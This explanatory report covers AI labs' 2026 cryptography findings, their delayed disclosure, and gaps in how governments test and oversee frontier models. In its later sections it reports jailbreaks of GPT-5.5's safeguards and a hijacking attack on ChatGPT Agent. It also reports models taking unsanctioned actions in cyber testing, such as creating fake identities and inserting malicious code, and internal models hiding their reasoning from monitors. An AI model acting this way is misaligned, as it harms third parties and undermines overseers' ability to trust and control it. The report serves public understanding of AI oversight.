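It is less certain that the pause was complete. Anthropic obtained its lattice results in November, a month after it had supposedly stopped, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* Perhaps the pause didn't cover that work, or a small team continued with the NSA's agreement, or one of the dates is wrong. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story, inferred that both companies were still running tests. AFP based this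 on a line in the joint statement saying that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. But the companies were citing an argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, which doesn't show what their own staff were doing.

### What anyone could see that autumn

By December, news readers could have guessed much of this. On 28 July, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found new theoretical vulnerabilities in two cryptographic algorithms, as L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reported. The findings included an attack on reduced versions of AES, a cipher that protects stored files and internet traffic. They also lowered the safety margin of a quantum-resistant scheme, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). No system in use was at risk, but Anthropic had publicly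 shown that a model could do original code-breaking research.

AI advanced even faster in general mathematics. In early September, an unreleased OpenAI system solved a problem with a million-dollar prize, Metz reported. In November, AI was central to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

The October result came closest to the theory behind encryption. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all be satisfied at once. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ choices of values. The hypothesis was that the time any method needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed number *c* above zero. OpenAI's model found a method whose time grows more slowly than this, however small *c* is. Lance Fortnow,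 a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, and its model had found the main algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its result.

None of these results breaks a code. Mathematicians had long worked as if the Riemann hypothesis were true, so the proof gave attackers no new tool. The running time of the best published method for factoring RSA numbers already grew more slowly than the minimum the other hypothesis sets for 3-SAT, so RSA's security had never depended on that hypothesis. An attacker can rewrite a code-breaking problem as a 3-SAT puzzle, but doing so adds very many variables, and the new method may be slower than existing attacks at that size.

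The results showed that models could find algorithms that experts had missed for decades. On 25 November, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that AI companies were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". He predicted that some of the algorithms would break cryptosystems in use, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Ten days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had been holding back discoveries, though they described weaknesses rather than a break.

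Officials therefore learned mainly that two companies had found real weaknesses in specific algorithms. The briefings added little to the general forecast that AI would threaten encryption. A forecast like Aaronson's gives an agency reason to investigate, but the agency can't use it to decide which of its systems to replace first.

The effect on policy is also easier to trace here than in any earlier episode, because a government agency gave a private disclosure as its reason for acting. The NSA wrote in its December warning that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". But the disclosures changed the speed of the policy more than its direction. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* points out that the government had already advised companies in June to speed up their encryption upgrades.

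### The public week, day by day

Rumours came first, and The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague posts by company employees and researchers who claimed to have seen the findings. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) says that Anthropic privately shared its lattice results with several cryptographers during November. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, Elon Musk posted that he had heard "from a few people" that a laboratory had cracked 2,048-bit RSA. Metz reported that Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

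On Sunday, 29 November, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper and posted a hash of its title. By the next morning, people had worked out the title. A good hash cannot be calculated backwards, but a title is short enough to guess, and anyone can hash guesses until one matches. Adding a long string of random characters to the title before hashing it would have prevented this.

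On the evening of Monday, 30 November, Anthropic published its lattice papers. An unreleased version of Claude had found a method that would, in theory, let a quantum computer solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods. The advantage appears only for keys much larger than anyone uses. As a made-up example, suppose that for a key of size *n* the old attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(1,000 + *n*/4). The new attack is faster only when *n* exceeds 4,000. When *n* is 1,000, it takes 2^1,250 steps and the old one takes 2^500.

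Claude's attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a team of 21 cryptographers who had worked with Anthropic on the findings, agreed that the papers contained no practical attack.

By early afternoon on Wednesday, 2 December, the government had issued two statements that seemed to conflict. In one, the NSA warned of a "significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". In the other, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director wrote that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use.

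Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that the two statements were "answering different questions". The joint statement concerned what attackers could do at the time, while the NSA was thinking of adversaries who record encrypted traffic and keep it until they can read it. Suppose a ministry needs four years to change its encryption and its messages must stay secret for 15 years. A message it sends in late 2030 under the old system must stay secret until 2045, so an attack that becomes practical in 2040 is already a problem in 2026.

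In their joint wording, officials denied only an "immediate and widespread" threat, which could be true even if a few systems faced an immediate threat or a widespread one were some years away. They also wrote that they had reached their assessment in consultation with the technology companies, so it wasn't fully independent of those companies.

The NSA addressed its detailed advice to agencies that run national security systems. It told them to upgrade hardware and software to post-quantum standards, and to isolate and monitor anything they couldn't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

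Late that night, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call. They said they "strongly support" the government's guidance, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Some versions of the statement also listed SpaceX. Musk said he had been busy and missed the request, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026).

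Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of the world's web traffic, was blunter. "Yes, we were briefed on something," he posted. "Yes, it's a big deal." So at least one company outside the AI industry had learned more than the public, though Prince didn't say who briefed it.

On Thursday, 3 December, Bitcoin fell to its lowest price in two years. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose more than 13% in early trading. D-Wave Quantum gained 11% and IonQ more than 15%, although both companies work on quantum computers and the discoveries had come from AI. Investors had no way to judge the findings, so they were reacting to the general alarm. The same day, the Financial Times reported that private discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the NSA's warning, and Google and Mozilla announced plans to move away from P-256, a widely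 used elliptic curve.

**Friday, 4 December.** Musk, who had joined the warnings early on Thursday, wrote that there was "no immediate risk". Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, jokingly claimed that someone had proved ordinary computers could quickly solve any problem that quantum computers can. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had to deny it.

On Saturday, 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement. The White House promoted it alongside a statement from Jay Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes this as an effort to avoid repeating the confusion of the days before. The paper's title comes from an unnamed US official, who also assured the public that nobody was draining bank accounts. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate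 threat to the public". This is a firmer denial than the government's on Wednesday because it leaves out the word "widespread". The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so the two reassurances are best read as one coordinated message.

### Confirmed, reported and withheld

| Claim | Status by 7 December |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic helped to find weaknesses in cryptography in use | Confirmed by both companies |
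| The discovery is new and valid | Confirmed by a named British official |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected | Stated by both companies, without published evidence |
| Google also told officials of progress | Reported by VandeHei without a named source |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | Reported by VandeHei without a named source |
| The NSA asked companies to pause | Reported by several outlets from unnamed sources |
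| Which algorithms are affected, and by how much | Withheld |
| How the attacks work and when researchers found them | Withheld |

The named official, Ollie Whitehouse, is chief technical officer of the UK National Cyber Security Centre. He told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid" but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. His comment matters because his agency advises the public on security and has no AI model to sell. However, the agency had learned of the discovery from the NSA, and the public can't tell whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the Americans.

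Whitehouse spoke of one discovery, and the companies of several weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic may have found the same thing or two different things.

The centre also said that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not the lattice methods in Anthropic's papers. Hindustan Times reported that a US official had drawn the same distinction on Wednesday. Many algorithms fit that description, and these statements do not identify the broken one. Prince advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve systems could both be vulnerable. Google's and Mozilla's decisions about P-256 do not show that elliptic curves are the problem, because both organisations would have had to replace that curve anyway due to quantum computers.

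### The case for secrecy and the case for telling people earlier

Security researchers normally report a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has had time to repair it. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first step, reporting privately. They had reason to be more careful than usual because a working attack on common encryption would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, while the companies were responsible for their own security. Even an announcement without details can help a rival, since it shows that a search for such an attack is likely to succeed.

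Knodel uses the lattice episode to make a good case for orderly disclosure. Cryptographers had already developed replacements and ways to switch to them in case an algorithm failed. In her account, the panic came from people who talked before the papers were out. She also warns that weakening a mathematical assumption is not the same as breaking a product that relies on it, a distinction that is usually lost in a leak.

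But the usual practice assumes that the maker can finish the repair in secret. Thousands of organisations have to replace RSA and elliptic curves, and they won't hurry unless someone tells them why. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to have the necessary protection in time. The share of British internet traffic that already had post-quantum protection was higher, at about 70%, according to Whitehouse in The Korea Times. However, a few large browsers and websites can account for much of that traffic while a hospital's old equipment still hasn't been upgraded.

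Delay also does harm that can't be undone. The NSA warned that adversaries are recording encrypted data. Each month of silence therefore lets them collect another month of messages encrypted under the old systems. People who could have switched in September had less reason to do so.

Keeping the encryption weaknesses secret would help only until someone else found them. OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses separately, as they had separately found ways to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If two companies could do it within months of each other, a third laboratory or a foreign government might too. The companies acknowledged this, writing that "American labs are not the only research labs".

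The length of the delay is hard to judge because the companies won't give the dates. VandeHei's talks began in the summer, but he describes them as being about faster progress, and the weaknesses may have been found later. If officials knew enough to warn the public in August, a warning then would have given organisations 53 months to meet Britain's January 2031 target for completing early migration, about 8% more than the 49 months they had from December. That is a modest gain for an organisation that hasn't started, but the earlier warning would have mattered more to people sending messages that must stay secret for decades.

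As a middle course between silence and full publication, the government could have named the affected algorithms and a date for replacing them while keeping the method secret. The December warning came close to this but left out the names, so organisations with limited money couldn't tell which systems to replace first. Officials presumably omitted the names because they would have narrowed a rival's search. The omission matters less to an organisation that needs to replace all of its old public-key cryptography anyway.

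On balance, withholding the method was right, and a few weeks of silence while the NSA checked the findings would also be easy to defend. The case for waiting several months is much weaker, because the fix was already known and the government had been recommending it since June. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected and that all three companies were pleased, which suggests they weren't the ones asking for a longer silence.

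The proposals that Reuters reported on 6 December, in Hindustan Times' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), would make secrecy last longer. According to Faisal, they would require government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work, limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption with AI, and give the NSA a first look at important findings. The agency has already shown the proposals to the companies.

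An early look would help the NSA warn the public sooner, but it would also give the agency time to use a weakness against foreign targets before anyone repairs it. The December warning is some evidence that the NSA put defence first in this case, though nobody outside the agency can tell what it did with the findings beforehand. Limits on commercial users would also keep independent cryptographers from testing new standards with a tool that a foreign government may still have.

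### What the companies' own actions signal

By the standard for costly signals, the decision not to publish is weak evidence, because a company gives up less by it if its claim is false. A company that has discovered nothing can announce that it can't share the details without losing the scientific credit that a major discovery would bring. The pause is weak evidence for the same reason, since a laboratory that is stuck loses less by stopping research than one that is close to a breakthrough. A company might also have paused to avoid a dispute with the government, after seeing what happened to Fable 5 in June.

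The changes OpenAI and Anthropic are making to their own systems are better evidence. Both are bringing their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with the most critical systems finishing earlier. Switching early takes engineers away from other work, which is more worthwhile for a company that knows its encryption is weak.

Suppose that the faster switch costs a company 10 units and is worth 3 if quantum computers are the only danger, or 15 if the company has found a real weakness. Let *g* be the company's gain from the publicity.

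- A company with a real discovery gains 15 + *g* − 10, so it benefits even without publicity.
- A company without one gains 3 + *g* − 10, so it benefits only if *g* is more than 7.

The action therefore separates the two companies as long as publicity is worth less than 7. It may be worth more, because Anthropic's shares rose 15% on rumours alone, and for a company of its size such a rise could be worth far more than the cost of new encryption. But Anthropic had only recently sold shares to the public, so investors could sue over a false statement about its discoveries. The NSA's public warning and Whitehouse's comment make it even less likely that Anthropic invented the discoveries, since both agencies employ people who can follow the mathematics.

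The faster switch is so far only a promise. Outsiders will be able to check part of it in 2027, because anyone who connects to a company's website can see which kind of encryption it offers. They won't be able to check the internal systems that hold the companies' models and unpublished findings, the systems a foreign intelligence service would most want to reach.

The companies could also have given the public a way to verify their findings later without helping an attacker. In April, Anthropic had published hashes of unrepaired software flaws so that it could later prove what it had known. The joint statement on encryption included no such hash. A hash of the findings, with enough random text added to prevent guessing, would have let OpenAI and Anthropic show exactly what they had found by December 2026 once the repairs are done.

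## Whether governments can check what they are shown

American officials learned about the encryption weaknesses because two companies chose to tell them. If the companies had kept quiet, officials would have had no reliable way to find out.

That is the usual position, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret from competitors, and what becomes public tends to circulate among experts without reaching the agencies that need it. Briefings to policymakers are infrequent, and usually general and sanitized. For example, IFP says nobody in government has the resources to find out whether AI systems already running on sensitive government networks contain flaws that an attacker could use.

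### Government testers

CAISI has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year. Congress provided $10 million and the rest comes from a federal technology loan. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs $350,000 a year including overheads, so the whole sum would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The eightfold funding gap mentioned earlier, which also appears in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), excludes the loan. Under either ratio, the British budget would be $80 million to $90 million. METR, a private nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, has also raised more than CAISI receives. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about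 $71 million in six months, though donors may pay that over several years.

A small team can still find things that a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI had early access to study the product's design but attacked the released version, so customers were already using the product when CAISI found the flaws.

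CAISI has had more trouble getting officials to act on its results. It seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department's June directive took them offline, according to Transformer, but its findings had little influence on the decision. Neither the companies nor the rest of the government has a legal duty to listen to it. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months.

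The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by CAISI. The difference may partly reflect what companies and officials choose to publish. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute also documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its cyber testing, most by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some were attempts to create fake online identities or insert malicious code into an open-source project.

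The NSA has the deepest expertise in hacking and codes, but its formal role in reviewing models covers only cyber ability and begins when a developer volunteers a model. Its intelligence powers are mainly for foreign targets, so it can't simply spy on an American laboratory to learn what it isn't shown. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

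All three bodies also need time. A model's best performance depends on the software and tools around it, and IFP points out that testers have to experiment to find a good set-up. They then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was faulty. A short test is therefore more likely to miss an ability than to show one the model lacks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test AI agents, even ones that only book flights. A tester who checks only that the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

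### GPT-5.5, a model tested but not cleared

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what a government body can find out when it has early access, skilled staff and no say in the outcome. The British institute found that the model was the best yet at individual cyber tasks. It could also complete the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that Mythos had been the first to finish, and it seemed almost as capable as Mythos at a full attack.

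Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public, but OpenAI decided to sell GPT-5.5 and rely on safeguards. The model would refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and answer some of them for vetted security workers. The institute's experts got past the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then changed them. Its own testers reported that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified, but the institute couldn't properly test that version.

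By launch day, a government body had good evidence that the model was powerful and that an earlier set of safeguards had failed. But officials had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards in the version released to customers worked. The company's result is also better evidence about known jailbreaks than about undiscovered ones.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer accepted that the new safeguards on GPT-5.5 might work, and that OpenAI could also monitor requests and ban suspicious accounts. But he objected that a private company was "grading its own homework" and that OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals all made the final decision about their own releases. In his view, testing has limited value if the testers can't verify that a model is safe and the company doesn't have to listen to them.

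He is right about the decision, but the test was more useful than "limited" suggests, because OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute broke them. Giving the institute a veto could backfire while access remains voluntary, since a company that expected a bad result could stop handing over its models. A veto would need to come with a legal right of access. A simpler remedy for the narrower problem would have been for OpenAI to stop changing the safeguards a week or two before launch and let the institute attack the final version.

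### What the law makes companies report

Developers have had no general federal duty to report their test results since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The most relevant duties are now in California and the European Union.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must send a summary of any assessment to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they give the office in writing.

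The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would have to contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human supervision
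- by escaping the control of its developer or user.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include cases where, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

These summaries are unusual in giving a government some information about models that no customer has used. But they need not contain test scores, and they can arrive late. If a model's abilities jump at a random point in a three-month cycle, the next summary is about six and a half weeks away on average. The office that receives the summaries specialises in emergencies and has no laboratory for testing AI. The law allows but doesn't require California to pass incident reports to the federal government, and the public can't obtain the reports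 or summaries through a records request.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore come well before release, but it mainly reports training computation, which is an imperfect guide to ability, as it was under Biden's order.

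Details of what the model can do come later, through a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, with their test results and their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on the European market, though in some circumstances the full version can follow up to 15 working days later. Signatories also promise a first report within days of a serious incident, with a limit of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model. The Commission's power to fine developers under these rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

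The Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the European market, so they probably don't cover a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, however capable the model is.

Either system might have failed to reveal the encryption findings. In California, a developer could argue that a person using a model's mathematics to break encryption does not count as a model attacking without supervision. The European code treats help with cyberattacks as a systemic risk, but the companies had not put those models on the market.

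### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story published by CNA, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic staff may otherwise talk to METR's team much as they would to a colleague.

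METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to black out information in narrow categories set in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

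Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the daily access, but bank examiners work for a government agency that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't ask them to leave. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and informs governments mainly by publishing.

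*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the terms of the agreements with four assessors that OpenAI announced on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people and four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some.

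OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

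Sam Altman had promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

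The evaluators' independence is also a concern, because the companies choose them. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and pays it directly. The two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

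These teams couldn't replace a capability briefing, even with generous access. OpenAI's four are studying whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. They might notice that a new model is much better at breaking codes, but they haven't been assigned to measure that.

### Models that stay inside

The gap matters more when the best models stay unreleased. On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models more powerful than any they sold and were struggling to control them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some of these models had concealed how they reached their answers or produced misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to use future frontier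 models only internally and whether to keep training new ones.

The claims about deception and loss of control come from unnamed people, but the existence of stronger models is better established. In August, Anthropic's risk report described "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that it was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. The autumn's mathematical results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude model, are evidence that anyone can examine.

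The table shows what each source would probably reveal if a company now trained a much better model, used it only for its own research and briefed nobody.

| Source | What it would probably reveal | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Nothing until the company offers the model for testing | No right of access |
| NSA review | Nothing until the company asks for an assessment | Voluntary, and limited to cyber ability |
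| SB 53 | A summary of any catastrophic risk assessment, within months | Goes to a state emergency office, with no test scores required |
| EU AI Act and code | A notice about training computation if the company plans to sell the model in Europe | Probably nothing about a model for internal use only |
| METR at Anthropic | Possibly a published finding, since METR can see internal systems | METR decides what to study, and Anthropic can require some cuts |
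| OpenAI's assessors | Behaviour and safeguards within the agreed scope | Short projects, with limits on publishing |
| Employees and the press | That a stronger model exists | Few details, and hard to verify |

A government would therefore probably hear that something had changed before it knew what the model could do. That might be enough for officials to ask the company for a briefing or a test, but they would still depend on the company's answer.

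### Who is left out

Legislators can hold hearings and closed briefings, but without CAISI's reports they have less to compare with what a company tells them. After reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials on 26 June to let the centre publish as much as possible. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) points out that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. After the Axios report in November, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm.

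Civilian agencies can miss out even when the government as a whole is well informed, as CISA did for weeks after the launch of Mythos. Allied governments depend on American companies and Washington. Transformer reported that foreign central banks and intelligence agencies worried in April that limiting Mythos to American organisations and the British institute had put them at a disadvantage. Britain has the better-funded testing institute, but its cyber security centre still learned of the encryption discovery from the NSA.

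The public sees what companies choose to publish and what evaluators and reporters can add. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that decisions with such large consequences should be explained in public. The government could publish more of its reports on how models perform, even if some findings have to stay secret.

### Proposals for closing the gap

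Money is the easiest part to fix. IFP estimates that a basic version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and that $84 million, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet, would let it do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it. Matching Britain's spending as a share of the government budget would take $850 million. The president's 2027 budget request, written before Mythos appeared, includes $27 million for CAISI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

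The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which would make the centre harder to sideline. Another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire an auditor but wouldn't have to follow its advice. Neither bill would let CAISI demand a model that a company hadn't offered, and more money wouldn't oblige anyone to heed the centre's results.

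The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the NSA's assessments. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. This check would take time from a review limited to 30 days, but it would add a second opinion without making the tests public.

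Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that safety shouldn't depend on which chief executive is in charge or "who they wish to brief". She also doubts that intelligence officials working closely with industry would be independent enough. Companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs join the private sector, so a government that wanted to check companies' claims without their help would have to compete with them for computing power and researchers.

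In August, OpenAI promised government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). It also plans to test tools that let reviewers trace how AI contributed to an official decision. The programme concerns how governments use AI for national security and doesn't give overseers any new access to OpenAI's unreleased models.

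One objection is that OpenAI would be training its own overseers. An inspector who learned about AI from OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's credits, might later have to judge whether an agency was right to rely on an OpenAI model. The inspector might know that model's strengths well and its rivals' hardly at all, or ask only the questions the training covered. OpenAI has included some protection, since the oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings, and the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible". Refusing all training would be worse, because inspectors who know nothing about AI would be easier to mislead. But $5 million is a small sum for a government, and Congress could pay CAISI or a university to provide the same training and let companies contribute guest speakers.
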